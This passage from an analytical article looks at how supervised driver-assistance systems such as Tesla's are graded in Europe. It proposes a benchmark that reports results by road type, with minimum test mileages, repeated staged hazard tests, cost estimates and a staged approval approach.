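A total of at least 160 earns "very good", 140 "good", 120 "moderate" and 100 "entry". For example, a car might score 95 for vehicle assistance, 60 for driver engagement and 80 for safety backup. Its total is 140, or "good", because only the lower of the first two scores is added to the safety backup score. Better steering alone would therefore not raise the total, but a driver engagement score of 95 would raise it to 175, or "very good".

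This is a good way to grade supervised systems, because smooth driving can tempt a driver to stop watching. A quarter of the driver-engagement score depends on the information buyers receive, including ten points for the system's name. A name gets all ten if it contains a form of "assist" and none if it implies self-driving. "Tesla Assisted Driving," which replaced "Full Self-Driving," would therefore get all ten.

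The protocol is a more limited measure of readiness for rural roads. All the collision scenarios in its definitions involve something stationary or travelling in the same direction as the car, whereas much of the danger on a country road comes from oncoming traffic. The final grade also combines highway and interurban assistance, so a rural buyer can't tell from it which kind of assistance the car does better.

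### What a better benchmark would report

A better benchmark would report results separately for each type of road, distinguishing at least motorways, fast two-lane roads, single-track lanes, main city streets and low-speed residential zones. For each type, it would give the miles driven, collisions, injuries, takeovers and serious breaches of traffic law. Any overall score should use the same road mix for every system.

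Each category would also need a minimum distance. The table below estimates how far a system must drive without a casualty or a death to show that its rate is no higher than the human one. The estimates apply the rule of three to the British casualty and death rates given earlier.

| Road type | Miles without a casualty | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 42 million | 2.3 billion |
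| Rural roads | 10 million | 480 million |
| Urban roads | 4.4 million | 640 million |

These are rough minimums. Motorways need the most miles because human drivers are so safe on them. A company could therefore have far more motorway miles than rural ones and still have weaker evidence that it matches human drivers on motorways. If a company has fewer miles than the minimum for a type of road, the benchmark should report "not enough data" instead of using a rate from another type.

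Rare hazards need staged tests like Dongchedi's, but repeated many times. Thirty passes in 30 attempts would put the failure rate below about 10 percent. The hazards should suit the road, so a system for country lanes would have to deal with an oncoming tractor on a blind bend, a flock of sheep and a flooded dip. Human drivers should face the same tests where this is safe. Organisers would also need to keep some scenarios secret, or developers could tune their systems to pass them.

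Finally, testers should report what the human was doing alongside every result. Benchmarks should keep collision counts from supervised driving separate from the results of staged tests and simulated replays, where the system drives on its own.

### Delay and its costs

Classifying results by road type is probably the cheapest improvement. Tesla's software already assigns each mile to one of four classes, so adding rural roads and 30 km/h zones should mostly require better map data. Staged tests cost more, but a test track can reuse its equipment for many cars.

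Meeting a minimum mileage is the expensive part. At an average of 35 mph, 10 million rural miles would take about 290,000 hours, or about a year for a hundred cars driving eight hours a day. If each hour cost $50 for the car and its driver, the total would be about $14 million, which a large carmaker could afford but many start-ups could not. No company could prove a low death rate before release.

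Customers can cover the distance much faster. Tesla's European customers drive over a million km a day with the system, a little over a third of it off highways. If half of that off-highway driving were on rural roads, they would cover 10 million rural miles in about three months. This is a strong argument for approving supervised systems early, as long as the manufacturer records which miles were rural.

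Delay would also mean more collisions if the system prevents them. Based on Tesla's August figures for Europe, manual drivers covering the same distances on highways and other roads would have had about 40 collisions, compared with 12 for drivers using the system. Of the 28 or so collisions apparently avoided, 16 were off highways. At a million km a day, a delay covering only non-highway roads would therefore lead to about five additional collisions a month, or fewer if people tend to use the system where driving is easier.

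These averages could still include a type of road where the system makes driving more dangerous, and the pedestrians and cyclists there have not agreed to take part in a trial. For a supervised system, a reasonable compromise is to approve highways first, add other road types once staged tests show no serious weakness, and suspend permission for any type where results deteriorate. RDW already requires monthly reports from Tesla, so it could watch for worsening results by asking for a finer breakdown by road type. The case for waiting is much stronger for a driverless system, because nobody in the car can correct a mistake while the evidence accumulates.
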